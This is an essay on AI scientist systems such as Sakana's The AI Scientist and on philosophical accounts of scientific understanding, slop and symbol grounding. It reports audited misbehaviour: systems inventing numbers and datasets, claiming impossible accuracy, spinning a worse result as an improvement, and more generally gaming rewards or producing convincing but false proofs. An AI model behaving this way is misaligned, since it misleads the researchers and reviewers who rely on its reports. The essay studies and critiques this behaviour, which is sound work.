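# Can AI scientist systems understand what they study? How slop differs from scientific insight

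## What AI scientist systems are and how they work

An AI scientist system is a language model, equipped with tools and run by a program, that carries out several or all steps of research with little human help. It may search the literature, propose a hypothesis, write and run the code for an experiment, analyse the results and write a paper about them. The first systems to attempt all these steps with language models appeared in 2024.

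*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the ambition to build AI scientists to DENDRAL, a Stanford project of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred the structure of molecules from mass spectra. King's own robot scientist, Adam, followed in the 2000s. Adam chose experiments that would distinguish between competing hypotheses about yeast genes, ran the experiments with laboratory robots, and then revised the probability of each hypothesis. But it worked in only one area of biology and relied on knowledge its builders had encoded in logic. Language models removed much of the need to encode knowledge by hand. They also made it very easy to produce text that looks like science whether or not there is any science behind it, which is a large part of why people now argue about what these systems understand.

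### Language models, agents and traces

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It works on tokens, which are pieces of text averaging roughly three quarters of a word, and for any sequence of tokens it gives a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers take text on the scale of the internet and adjust the network's numerical weights, $\theta$, so that the token that actually came next gets a high probability. For a text $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ this means making the following sum small:

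$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

The formula has no term for whether the text is true. A model lowers the sum by learning whatever makes text predictable, including grammar, facts, the conventions of scientific prose and perhaps, though this is disputed, some of the structure of the world that the text describes.

Post-training then changes how the model behaves. One method uses human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and the language model learns by trial and error to produce answers that score well. Another method uses checkable rewards. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Learning from rewards can produce solutions that no person had thought of, but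 it can also produce ways to score well without doing the task. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour in AI systems, and many of them are of this second kind. Both methods are hard to apply to research, because people can prefer a wrong paper and few scientific claims come with a program that checks them.

A language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program connects it to tools and runs it in a loop. The model writes a command, the program executes it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. This program, called the scaffold, supplies the prompts, tools and memory and sets the order of steps. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) uses the word "harness" for much the same thing. The trained language model inside is called the base model, and builders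 can often replace it with a newer one without changing the scaffold. The trace is the full record of one run, including all the reasoning, tool calls and results. It matters because the finished paper is only the system's summary of what it did and can be wrong.

### The AI Scientist, step by step

The best-documented example is The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with researchers at the University of Oxford, the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute. It does research on machine learning, where experiments are computer programs and need no laboratory. The first version appeared in 2024 and the second in 2025. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed account, was published in *Nature* in March 2026. A longer version, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026),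 adds the prompts, the settings and a list of failures.

It first prompts the base model to act as an ambitious PhD student and propose a research idea, with a title, a hypothesis, an experimental plan and, in the first version, the model's own ratings out of ten for interest, novelty and feasibility. The scaffold keeps an archive of earlier ideas and gives it to the model before prompting for another. It also searches Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and drops ideas that look too similar to published work.

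The two versions differ most in how they run experiments. Version 1 needs a template, which is working code that a person has written for a standard training run. A coding assistant edits that code for up to five experiments and tries up to four times to repair one that crashes. Version 2 writes its own starting code and then searches a tree of attempts. Each node in the tree is one attempt, with a plan, a script and the script's output. If the script crashes, the scaffold marks the node as buggy. If it runs, a model that can read images inspects the plots, and a misleading or unlabelled plot also gets the node marked as buggy. The scaffold then picks several nodes to extend in parallel, repairing buggy ones and refining promising ones. The search has four stages: getting a prototype working, tuning its settings, carrying out the main research plan, and removing components one at a time to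 see which mattered. At the end of each stage a language model picks the best node, and the next stage starts from that node.

The system writes the paper by filling in a conference template from its notes and plots and searching for papers to cite. In the last step, an automated reviewer uses a base model to write five reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, then calls the model again to merge them into one decision.

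The builders tested this reviewer on papers that ICLR, another leading conference, had already accepted or rejected. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its hit rates on accepted and on rejected papers) was 66% on papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in its training data. Human reviewers also scored 66% in a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, where two committees judged the same submissions, though those were different papers. The automated reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human committees, but the humans rejected far more of the papers that had been accepted. So at its default setting the automated reviewer is lenient, which is the wrong kind of error for a filter against bad papers. The leniency also depends on the base model. Yamada and colleagues found that with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the base model, the reviewer rejected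 88% of the papers that had been accepted.

One paper from version 1 is representative of its output. The system proposed splitting a small network, of the kind used to generate images, into two branches, one for overall shape and one for detail, with a learned weight to balance them. It wrote the code, ran the comparisons and reported its main numbers accurately. On one test dataset the error measure fell by 12.8%. On another it rose from 0.090 to 0.093, which the paper presented as a "3.3% improvement". The paper also named the wrong graphics processors; the system had no way of knowing which ones had been used. More relevant to understanding, the system's builders noted that the method may work for a different reason from the one the paper gives. Because of a coding error, little about the "detail" branch suited it to detail, and the network may simply have learned to divide the work between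 two specialists. The builders compare the system to an early-stage researcher who can execute an idea competently but may not be able to interpret why it succeeded.

### The workshop submissions

In 2025, with the organisers' agreement, the team submitted three papers from version 2 to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", an ICLR workshop on negative results and disappointments in deep learning. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and its average of 6.33 was above the average acceptance threshold. The other two fell short. The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had planned from the start. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the paper therefore never went through the organisers' final check, where they could still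 have rejected it.

Nobody edited the papers, but people did choose them. The supplement gives the numbers from which the team kept one at each step:

| Paper submitted | Ideas | Experimental attempts | Write-ups | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 25 | 8 | 24 | Above the threshold (6, 7, 6) |
| Label noise and calibration | the same 25 | 6 | 7 | Below |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | Below |

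Lu and colleagues answer that without this filtering the same papers would still have existed, among many others and at greater total cost. They are right, and this shows that the system can produce such a paper, but not that it can tell which of its 24 write-ups is the good one. Picking the good one is a fair part of what a scientist does.

One acceptance out of three is weak evidence of the system's ability, because the workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, against 32% for the main conference. At that rate, three ordinary submissions would yield at least one acceptance about 97% of the time. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said that a mediocre graduate student would do as well. But three papers are also too few to show that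 the system is worse than the average human entrant. The team's own reviewers judged that none of the three met the main conference's standard.

The accepted paper tested whether a network learns to combine arithmetic operations better when training penalises large jumps between the representations of successive symbols, and found that it does not. When the team read the code, they discovered that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, which undermines a test of generalisation. They also noticed that the paper's wording could lead readers to think the penalty applied to the network's internal memory, when it applied to the inputs. Peer review of a finished manuscript is not designed to catch either problem. One workshop reviewer described the penalty as applying to the internal memory, and scored the paper 7.

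### Independent audits, and what the builders concede

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran version 1, with GPT-4o as the base model, to look for ways to make recommender systems use less energy. They supplied a template, a dataset of film ratings and two seed ideas, and the system added ten more ideas. It labelled all twelve as novel, including micro-batching, a textbook technique. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors that the system could not repair. The system produced seven papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers.

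In one experiment, the system was supposed to vary a setting from 2 to 5, but its code never changed it from 2. It also never re-ran the baseline, and then reported that an approximation had beaten the more thorough method it approximates, which is impossible by design. Anyone who understood the method would have questioned that result. The system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers, partly for sound reasons, but it missed the most serious errors.

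Beel and his co-authors estimated that each paper required about $6 and 3.5 hours of human work, and compared the quality to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. They acknowledge that their audit was limited to one dataset, one topic and one template. It also covers only the older version.

Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and colleagues tested version 2 on a dataset with deliberate noise, which made perfect accuracy impossible. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) says the system reported 95% accuracy and sometimes 100%. Version 2 and another system, Agent Laboratory, both seem to have sometimes made up a dataset, analyzed that instead, and named the original dataset in the paper. Shah wants journals and conferences to audit traces and code along with the manuscript, since the manuscript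 alone would not reveal this.

Yamada and colleagues, who built the system, concede much of this. They list naive ideas, ideas that repeat from run to run, faulty implementations, unfair comparisons and invented details, and they advise readers to treat the papers as hints to follow up rather than take the science at face value. They expect better base models to fix many of these faults, but they do not expect scaling alone to fix two weaknesses. The system recombines known ideas but shows no sign of producing a hypothesis that changes how a field thinks, and it lacks "taste", the ability to tell whether a strange result is a bug or a discovery. They offer one anecdote against the first weakness, in which the system proposed an idea that a human team later developed, independently and better, into a journal article.

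All of these results come from base models of 2025 or earlier, and newer systems have followed. ScientistTwo, from Google, takes problems from published machine learning papers and tries to improve on the published method. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SAGE, which focuses on diagnosing why an experiment failed. SAGE scored 52.0 against 48.2 for version 2 of The AI Scientist, but the only judge was a single language model, so the gap doesn't mean much. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a measured limitation is evidence about one model on one date, while evidence of an ability doesn't become outdated in the same way. That seems right as a rule for reading these audits, though it doesn't settle whether newer models will overcome every limitation.

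### Other kinds of system, and what people still supply

Some systems generate hypotheses for human laboratories to test. Google's Co-Scientist uses several agents to propose, debate and rank biomedical hypotheses. Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, picked a candidate drug for a condition that causes vision loss, proposed experiments and analysed the data. Data-analysis agents start from a dataset and a goal. The University of Melbourne's *When AI co-scientists accelerate the pace of science* describes three research teams that are trying out this approach. Self-driving laboratories choose and run physical experiments with robots, usually towards a fixed objective. Swarms are large groups of agents that work in parallel and share results.

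In most of these systems, people still supply the question, the data and the standard of success. The AI Scientist took its topic from the workshop's theme. Its prompt listed ten example datasets, and for the pest-detection paper the team found the data by hand. Success meant improving a metric and then getting a good mark from a reviewer modelled on those at a human conference. ScientistTwo's tasks come with the data and a program that scores the result.

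Gusev and Bernal Neira removed as much of the human contribution as they could. In September 2026 they reported giving swarms of ordinary coding agents a statement of scope, sometimes as wide as a whole field, along with papers, computing tools and an instruction to make real, correct and useful progress without stopping. They supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they estimate that a full review would take months. The human contribution moved largely to the end, where someone has to decide which results are correct, new and worth having. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise treats validation as the new bottleneck. Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026)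 places the difficulty earlier, in letting scientists steer a project when new evidence changes which question is worth asking.

### Three open questions

The first is what separates slop from insight. Slop is high-volume output that looks like research and takes little effort to produce, but adds little or nothing that is true, new and explanatory. A scientific insight is a true and new idea that explains something and lets others predict, intervene or ask better questions. The workshop paper shows that good reviews cannot settle whether a paper is slop or insight.

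People also disagree about whether more of the same training would steadily improve scientific understanding in today's systems, or whether they lack something such training can't supply. Scientific understanding here means the ability to use an explanation to say what would happen if conditions changed and where the explanation stops holding. Some critics blame a lack of grounding, the connection of words and symbols to the world through perception, experiment or other feedback that can prove them wrong. Others blame a lack of research judgement, the ability to choose questions worth asking and recognise which results matter. Even people who have worked closely with The AI Scientist disagree. Beel and colleagues call the faults they found in it technical hurdles, not fundamental barriers, while its builders doubt that scaling alone will supply research taste.

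The third question is what would signal a step change, meaning a change in kind or pace that earlier trends did not predict. Jeff Clune, a senior researcher behind The AI Scientist, told Scientific American to expect "a lot of slop and garbage" in the very short term and, eventually, systems far better at science than people. He gave no date for the second phase. The number of accepted papers could rise in either phase, so a rise alone would not signal a step change.

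## What scientific understanding requires, and how slop differs from insight

Understanding something takes more than predicting it correctly. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment and the products of every chemical reaction. Scientists would use it constantly, but they would also want to know how it arrived at its predictions. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the folded shapes of proteins, is a real but much narrower example. Krenn and colleagues called it an oracle, and Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*, still hold that it falls short of understanding because it does not show why proteins fold as they do.

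Saying what the oracle lacks is harder, and defining it so that we can test a machine for it is harder still.

### Recognising what a theory implies

Krenn and colleagues start from the account of understanding in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003). Henk de Regt, a philosopher at Radboud University, has developed it since. On this account, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and does not contradict itself. A theory is intelligible to them if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation.

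*Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) explains that applying a theory to a particular star or molecule requires building a model, which means deciding what to leave out and what to approximate. Neither the theory nor the data determine those decisions, and a scientist with no feel for the theory will make them badly.

Intelligibility depends on the scientist's skills as well as on the theory, so a theory may be intelligible to one group but not to another. Passing the calculation test is sufficient to show that a theory is intelligible to someone, but not necessary, so a theory that fails may still be intelligible. De Regt designed the test for mathematical theories like those of physics, and he and his co-authors found that it fitted some of the nine disciplines they compared better than others. Astrophysicists understand a simulation when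 they can see how its assumptions shaped its results, which is close to the original idea. Psychological theories are mostly qualitative and tend to explain only how something could happen. In mathematics, every proof shows that a theorem is true, but only some also show why.

The ban on exact calculation is hard to apply to a computer, because everything a computer does is calculation. A language model that answers "slower" without writing down an equation has still carried out billions of multiplications. Presumably the rule should forbid only solving the theory's own equations to get the answer. But people need qualitative shortcuts because they calculate slowly, and a machine that solves equations quickly may not need them much.

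### What would happen if conditions changed

Another approach avoids this problem by considering only whether the answers are right and over how wide a range of cases. It comes from the philosopher James Woodward, whose *Making Things Happen* (2003) treats an explanation as showing what an outcome depends on. Anyone who has a good explanation can say how the outcome would have differed if an intervention had changed one of those factors. Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski later used this idea to measure understanding by how many what-if questions about a phenomenon an agent can answer correctly.

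A pendulum shows how this separates an explanation from a good fit to data. Suppose someone in a laboratory on Earth times small swings of pendulums of many lengths and fits a curve to the results. With the period $T$ in seconds and the length $L$ in metres, the best curve is $T = 2.006\sqrt{L}$. Physics gives a law instead:

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{L}{g}}$$

Here $g$ is the strength of gravity, 9.81 m/s² on Earth. For a one-metre pendulum, the curve and the law both give about 2.0 seconds. Timing more small swings in that laboratory won't distinguish them, because 2.006 is $2\pi/\sqrt{9.81}$.

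On the Moon, $g$ is 1.62 m/s² and the law gives about 4.9 seconds. The curve doesn't include gravity, so it still gives 2.0. The experimenter could time pendulums on the Moon and fit a new curve, but still couldn't predict the period on Mars.

Someone who understands pendulums can tell without the formula how weaker gravity or a heavier bob would affect the speed of the swing. Gravity pulls the bob back towards the lowest point, so the bob returns more slowly when gravity is weaker. A heavier bob makes no difference, because doubling the mass doubles the pull but also makes the bob twice as hard to move. This is the kind of qualitative recognition de Regt has in mind, so his test and Woodward's agree in this example.

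The law has limits too. The exact equation of motion for a pendulum at angle $\theta$ from the vertical is

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = -\frac{g}{L}\sin\theta$$

and physicists get the simple law by replacing $\sin\theta$ with $\theta$. For small angles the two are almost equal. For a pendulum that swings out to a largest angle $\theta_0$, measured in radians, the true period is

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{L}{g}}\left(1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16} + \cdots\right)$$

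At 10° the correction is about 0.2%, too small to notice with a stopwatch. At 90° it is about 18%.

| One-metre pendulum | Fitted curve | Simple law | True period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, small swing | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Moon, small swing | 2.0 s | 4.9 s | 4.9 s |
| Earth, swing out to 90° | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.4 s |

A person who has only memorised the simple law can answer the Moon question but will get the large swing wrong. Knowing where the law comes from lets someone see that it must fail there, because $\sin\theta$ is smaller than $\theta$, so the real pull is weaker than the law assumes and the bob takes longer to return. Knowing where an explanation stops holding is therefore a harder test of understanding than applying it to a new case.

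*Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets de Regt's idea beside a rival one from the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, who sees understanding as compression, meaning a short description that captures a lot of information. The pendulum suggests that compression alone isn't enough. The fitted curve describes data from Earth as briefly as the law does, and the law compresses better only once the data include other places.

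In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), including de Regt, propose turning these ideas into an exam with three levels of questions. What-questions ask for facts, such as the charge of the electron. Why-questions ask for explanations, often of a contrast, such as why patient A rather than patient B got better with a given treatment. What-if questions ask what would happen under changed conditions. Some change a quantity inside the model, such as the stiffness of a spring with a weight on it, and others change one of the model's assumptions, as when the spring breaks. The score would depend on how many questions the person or machine answers correctly, with some questions counting more than others.

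One reviewer objected that what-if questions alone should be enough. Barman and colleagues kept the easier levels so that the exam could measure partial understanding, which seems sensible for systems that are improving. Their proposal is a framework that leaves experts in each field to write the questions and doesn't set a passing score. The answers must be hard to look up, so the Moon pendulum is a poor choice for a language model trained on most physics textbooks. To test for new understanding, Barman and colleagues suggest listing what-if questions that nobody can answer yet, recording a machine's answers, and marking them once scientists know the correct ones.

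### Explaining it to someone else

Krenn and colleagues offer two conditions, either of which would be enough to show that a machine understands. The first is de Regt's condition, plus the requirement that the machine use the consequences it recognises in a new context. The second is that the machine can transfer its understanding to a human expert. They argue that scientists recognise new understanding in each other by acquiring it themselves.

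In the test they build on this, a human or machine teacher explains a theory and its characteristic consequences to a human student. A referee then questions the teacher and student separately. If the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations across a variety of contexts, the teacher has understanding. When Krenn and colleagues surveyed dozens of scientists for the paper, they found no case of a computer that had reached new scientific understanding on its own. People had reached the understanding themselves, using computers to observe things they otherwise couldn't or as a source of ideas.

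Barman and colleagues raise three objections to the test. A teacher who understands the material could fail because the student is slow. A teacher and a student who are both wrong in the same way could pass. The result may also depend on who the referee is and which contexts they pick. They propose instead to give the student one exam before the lessons and a different one on the same material afterwards, and to examine the teacher separately. The teacher needs a separate exam because a good textbook, which understands nothing, would also raise the student's score.

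Krenn and colleagues introduce transfer as a sufficient condition, but then add that a machine which truly understands something will be able to explain it, even if it is far beyond what experts know. This makes transfer necessary as well. They offer it as a belief without much argument, and plenty of good scientists teach badly. *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) questions whether a machine needs any understanding of its own to bring new understanding to people, which casts doubt on whether transfer is sufficient. Transfer therefore looks like a better test of whether a result is useful to science than of whether the machine that produced it understands.

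### Does understanding need experience, or truth?

Barman and colleagues reject a traditional view that understanding is an inner state, such as a mental representation or the feeling of things falling into place. On that view, a machine with no inner life could answer every question correctly and understand nothing. But teachers find out what students understand through exams and exercises, without inspecting their brains. The feeling is also unreliable, since people who are sure they know how a zip works often discover that they don't when they try to explain it. The philosopher Luciano Floridi objects that language models don't reason as brains do. Barman and colleagues reply that it is unclear why different mechanisms could not support the same ability.

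Thais and colleagues hold that understanding requires more than correct output. They describe it as a cognitive achievement by an agent, who has to engage with results and grasp the mechanisms behind them. But they list familiar abilities as part of understanding: answering why and what-if questions, and applying knowledge to related situations.

As far as science is concerned, Barman and colleagues seem to have the better argument about experience. Nothing in the pendulum example depends on whether the one who answers feels anything. The critics do have a point about tests, though. Any exam is a sample, and a student who has memorised past papers can hand in the same answers as one who has learned the physics. What goes on inside a system then matters as evidence about how it would answer the questions that nobody asked. (Whether training on text alone can give a system's words any meaning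 is a separate dispute.)

The accounts also disagree about whether understanding requires truth. According to *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), nearly all epistemologists hold that a person can understand why something happens only if the explanation is true. Barman and colleagues answer that this would leave much of past and present science without understanding, because scientists rely on idealised models and on theories that later turn out to be false. The simple pendulum law, for example, is strictly false because it assumes a weightless string, no air and very small swings. But it is right about what the period depends on, and a competent user knows roughly when its assumptions start to matter. If "true" means right about what depends on what, within a known range, much of the disagreement disappears. A machine that predicts well but gives a false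 explanation would still not meet this standard for understanding.

### What people mean by slop

The programmer Simon Willison defines slop as AI-generated content that nobody requested or reviewed. Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, doubt that a strict definition is possible and describe a typical case instead. Typical slop looks competent but has little substance, takes far less effort to make than it would without AI, and can be mass-produced. They also think slop can be useful, and give scientists publishing a series of incremental advances as an example.

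Effort and origin explain why there is so much slop, but they are poor guides to whether a given paper is slop. A correct and important proof would not be slop just because someone obtained it with a one-line prompt. Bresnahan (2026) similarly argues in *LLMs and the work of science* that knowing a language model was involved helps very little, by itself, in judging whether research is good. Bresnahan asks instead what the researchers tested, whether the evidence supports the conclusions, whether others can reproduce the work, and whether the authors understand it and take responsibility for it.

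In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) tried to identify slop from the text itself. They asked 19 people who work in fields such as writing, linguistics, language technology and philosophy to define it, and sorted the answers into three groups of faults: little relevant information, inaccuracy or bias, and bad writing, such as repetition, incoherence or the wrong tone. Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries, some written by people and some by AI. The editors often highlighted the same passages as faulty, but they agreed on whether a whole text was slop only about as often as chance would predict. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 between pairs of editors. A measure better suited to uneven labels gave 0.07 to 0.21, which is still low.

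The more faults the editors marked in a text, the more likely they were to call it slop, so the word has some meaning. Irrelevance was among the strongest predictors. GPT-5 and two other language models labelled between 3% and 8% of the texts as slop, while the editors labelled about a third, and the models' agreement with the editors was close to zero. Newer models may do better. The larger difficulty is that the worst faults in research are often not in the prose. The main flaw in The AI Scientist's accepted workshop paper, for instance, was in the code.

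The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986) distinguishes bullshitting from lying. A liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter cares only whether the words have the right effect, not whether they are true. The second description seems to fit text from a model whose pretraining objective has no term for truth. But it concerns a speaker's attitude, and it is unclear whether language models have attitudes. An auditor can instead ask whether the paper would have come out differently if the facts had been different. Beel and his co-authors audited a system that reported varying a setting its code never changed, so the setting's real effect could not have influenced the result. The code and the trace are enough to establish this, without deciding what the system cares about.

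People who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their builders intend, use "slop" more specifically to mean work that satisfies whoever judges it without solving the problem. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), the researcher Abram Demski describes asking language models for help with mathematics and getting plausible proofs that assumed, in one step, what they were meant to prove. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a while, and the errors in proofs from OpenAI's o1 took him longer to find. He concluded that the models' output was becoming convincing faster than it was becoming correct.

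A commenter on the post objected that slop comes from AI that doesn't work very well, and so would disappear as systems improve. Demski replied that a system's abilities depend on the feedback it gets. It can excel where people can test it quickly and fail abruptly just beyond that point, and people who have only seen it excel will not notice. His evidence is one person's experience with models from early 2025 and before, and models have become far better at proofs since then. As a remedy, he suggested asking for a proof that a computer can check, but most sciences have no such checker. In those fields, improvement could make slop either rarer or harder to recognise, and a judge who relies on how convincing the work looks could not tell which had happened.

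### Error, fraud and routine work

A false result isn't necessarily slop. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy reported neutrinos that appeared to travel faster than light. A badly connected cable had thrown off their timing. But they had spent months looking for a mistake, and they described their method in detail and asked others to find what they had missed. Their claim could be tested, and further checks eventually showed that it was wrong.

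Fraud involves an intention to deceive. Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, fabricated data for a series of celebrated papers on tiny transistors until an investigation exposed him in 2002. In Nihar Shah's tests, AI scientist systems also seem to have made up datasets. These look much like Schön's and harm readers in the same way, but calling them fraud would require evidence that the systems intended to deceive, which isn't needed to call them slop.

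Routine work is the hardest to separate from slop. *The Age of Academic Slop is Upon Us*, by a former associate editor of the journal *Security Studies*, argues that people should stop using the word for competent AI-written papers. Its example is a paper that the political scientist Andy Hall produced in about an hour by having Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, replicate and extend one of his old studies on voting by mail. The editor expects many such papers, most of which will be sound but dull and narrowly useful, and compares them to what Thomas Kuhn called normal science, the everyday work of solving puzzles within a framework the field already accepts.

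The editor is right that this isn't slop. Finding out whether an old result holds for newer elections is a small but real gain that others can build on, even if the work took little effort. The difficult cases are correct papers that nobody will ever have a reason to use. The editor worries about a mass of them that exist only to pad CVs, a worry much older than language models. Asterisk's *Saving Academics from Themselves* describes a 1963 letter to *Science* in which Bernard Forscher compared facts to bricks and explanations to buildings. In Forscher's story, the brickmakers come to value bricks for their own sake and make so many that the builders can no longer find the ones they need.

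### Slop describes the output, understanding the producer

Slop is a property of a piece of work, while understanding is an ability of whoever produced it. Readers therefore can't safely infer from a bad paper that its producer understands nothing, or from a good one that its producer understands a great deal.

Understanding and insight often go together. In the seventeenth century, Christiaan Huygens knew that a pendulum's period grows with the size of its swing. He worked out the curve along which the period stays constant, and hung his clock pendulums between curved plates that made the bob follow it. He understood pendulums, and his result was an insight. At the other extreme, the paper in Beel's audit that reported an impossible result was slop, and its producer gave no sign of noticing that anything was wrong.

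But people who understand their subject also produce slop. *The AI Scientist*, a lesson from Bergstrom and West's online course on language models, describes a published paper on surgical care for infants that contains a chatbot's apology for having no access to patient data. Its authors presumably knew a good deal about surgery, but they had evidently not read their own paper. A reader of the *Security Studies* editor's essay gives a more ordinary example, the "minimally publishable" papers that academics write without having to think very hard.

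Krenn and colleagues describe a program that designs quantum optics experiments and represents each one as a graph. It answered an open question about how to produce certain states that quantum computers need, then reduced its solution to a core in which physicists could see a new interference effect. They could use that effect elsewhere without further computation. Krenn and colleagues don't credit the program with understanding, because it could not explain the effect in terms of quantum theory. People supplied the theory, so one might say that the physicists and the program shared the insight. Stuart allows for something like this in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, which distinguishes three possible holders of understanding: individual people, teams that may include AI, and AI systems.

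These combinations are unlikely to be equally common. A producer that understands its subject can discard its own bad results, while one that doesn't has to rely on luck or on someone else to pick out the good ones. A steady run of insights that nobody else has selected would therefore be much better evidence of understanding than a single insight.

### A checklist for insight

An insight must do well on all five points below. Slop does badly on most of them, while normal science usually does well on all but novelty. The fitted pendulum curve is true and useful on Earth, but it explains nothing and fails on the Moon.

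- True: does the evidence support the claim, within limits that the work states? Answering this often takes the code and the trace as well as the paper.
- New: did the field already know it? The AI Scientist's micro-batching idea fails here, and would fail even if everything else about it were right.
- Explains: does it show what the result depends on? Krenn and colleagues give the example of a record-breaking battery material, which could transform an industry without adding to understanding if chemists could not apply the underlying principle elsewhere.
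- Survives changed conditions: does the explanation give correct answers in cases unlike the ones it came from, and is it clear where it will fail? In mathematics this means knowing which assumptions a proof needs and what happens without them.
- Usable by others: can other people check it at a reasonable cost and use it in their own work? *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) adds a reason to care about this: understanding that people do not pass on does not last.

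## Arguments that current systems cannot understand in principle, and the replies

To show that AI scientist systems cannot in principle understand what they study, critics must argue that something will still be missing after any amount of further training of the same kind, since poor papers from today's systems do not show what later systems will be unable to do. Critics have made several such arguments, but they disagree about what is missing, and their arguments cover different systems. A correct argument about models trained only on text may not apply to an agent that runs experiments.

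### Words without a world

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more characters, and nothing connects a character to a thing. Harnad was writing about the AI of his day, programs that manipulated symbols by fixed rules. His proposed solution was that a system could learn to recognise a few categories from its senses, perhaps with a neural network, and define other words in terms of those. Anyone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "a horse with stripes".

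Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who both work on language and computation, applied the problem to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, namely what a speaker intends to convey.
2. A model trained only on text gets the words and never the other side of the relation.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from one side of it.
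4. So a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

They illustrate it with an octopus. Two English speakers on separate desert islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and, without ever seeing the islands, learns which replies tend to follow which messages. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It handles small talk well, and when the islander describes a new coconut catapult, it can give a passable reply by praising it. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

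Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got nothing useful back. Current models give sensible advice about bears, because their training text contains far more about bears than the octopus overheard. This makes the story less persuasive, since it relied largely on the octopus failing, though Bender and Koller could answer that such a model still doesn't know what a bear is.

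The premise that one side of a relation reveals nothing about the other looks too strong. People write about the world, so text carries some of the world's structure. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). They could work out from the network's internal activity which squares held which discs. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to fit that position. In *LLMs have "mental" models*, Robertson and Wolff use language models' answers to pulley problems to argue that these models also contain a representation of the pulley systems.

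Structure alone does leave something out. A weight on a spring and the charge in a simple electrical circuit obey these two equations:

$$m\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} = -kx \qquad\qquad L\frac{d^2q}{dt^2} = -\frac{q}{C}$$

In the first equation, $x$ is the position of a mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$. In the second, $q$ is the charge on a capacitor $C$ connected to a coil $L$. The equations differ only in their letters, so a learner that had only the equation could not tell a spring from a circuit. It could still correctly predict that doubling $m$ or $L$ slows the oscillation by a factor of about 1.4. A system can therefore answer what-if questions correctly as long as someone else has connected the letters to physical quantities.

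*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes a similar view from Luciano Floridi and his co-authors, who hold that language models work with symbols that people have already grounded. This borrowed grounding is enough for things people have already written about, such as springs and bears. It helps less in research, where nobody has yet written about the thing to be discovered and an experiment has to connect the symbols to the world.

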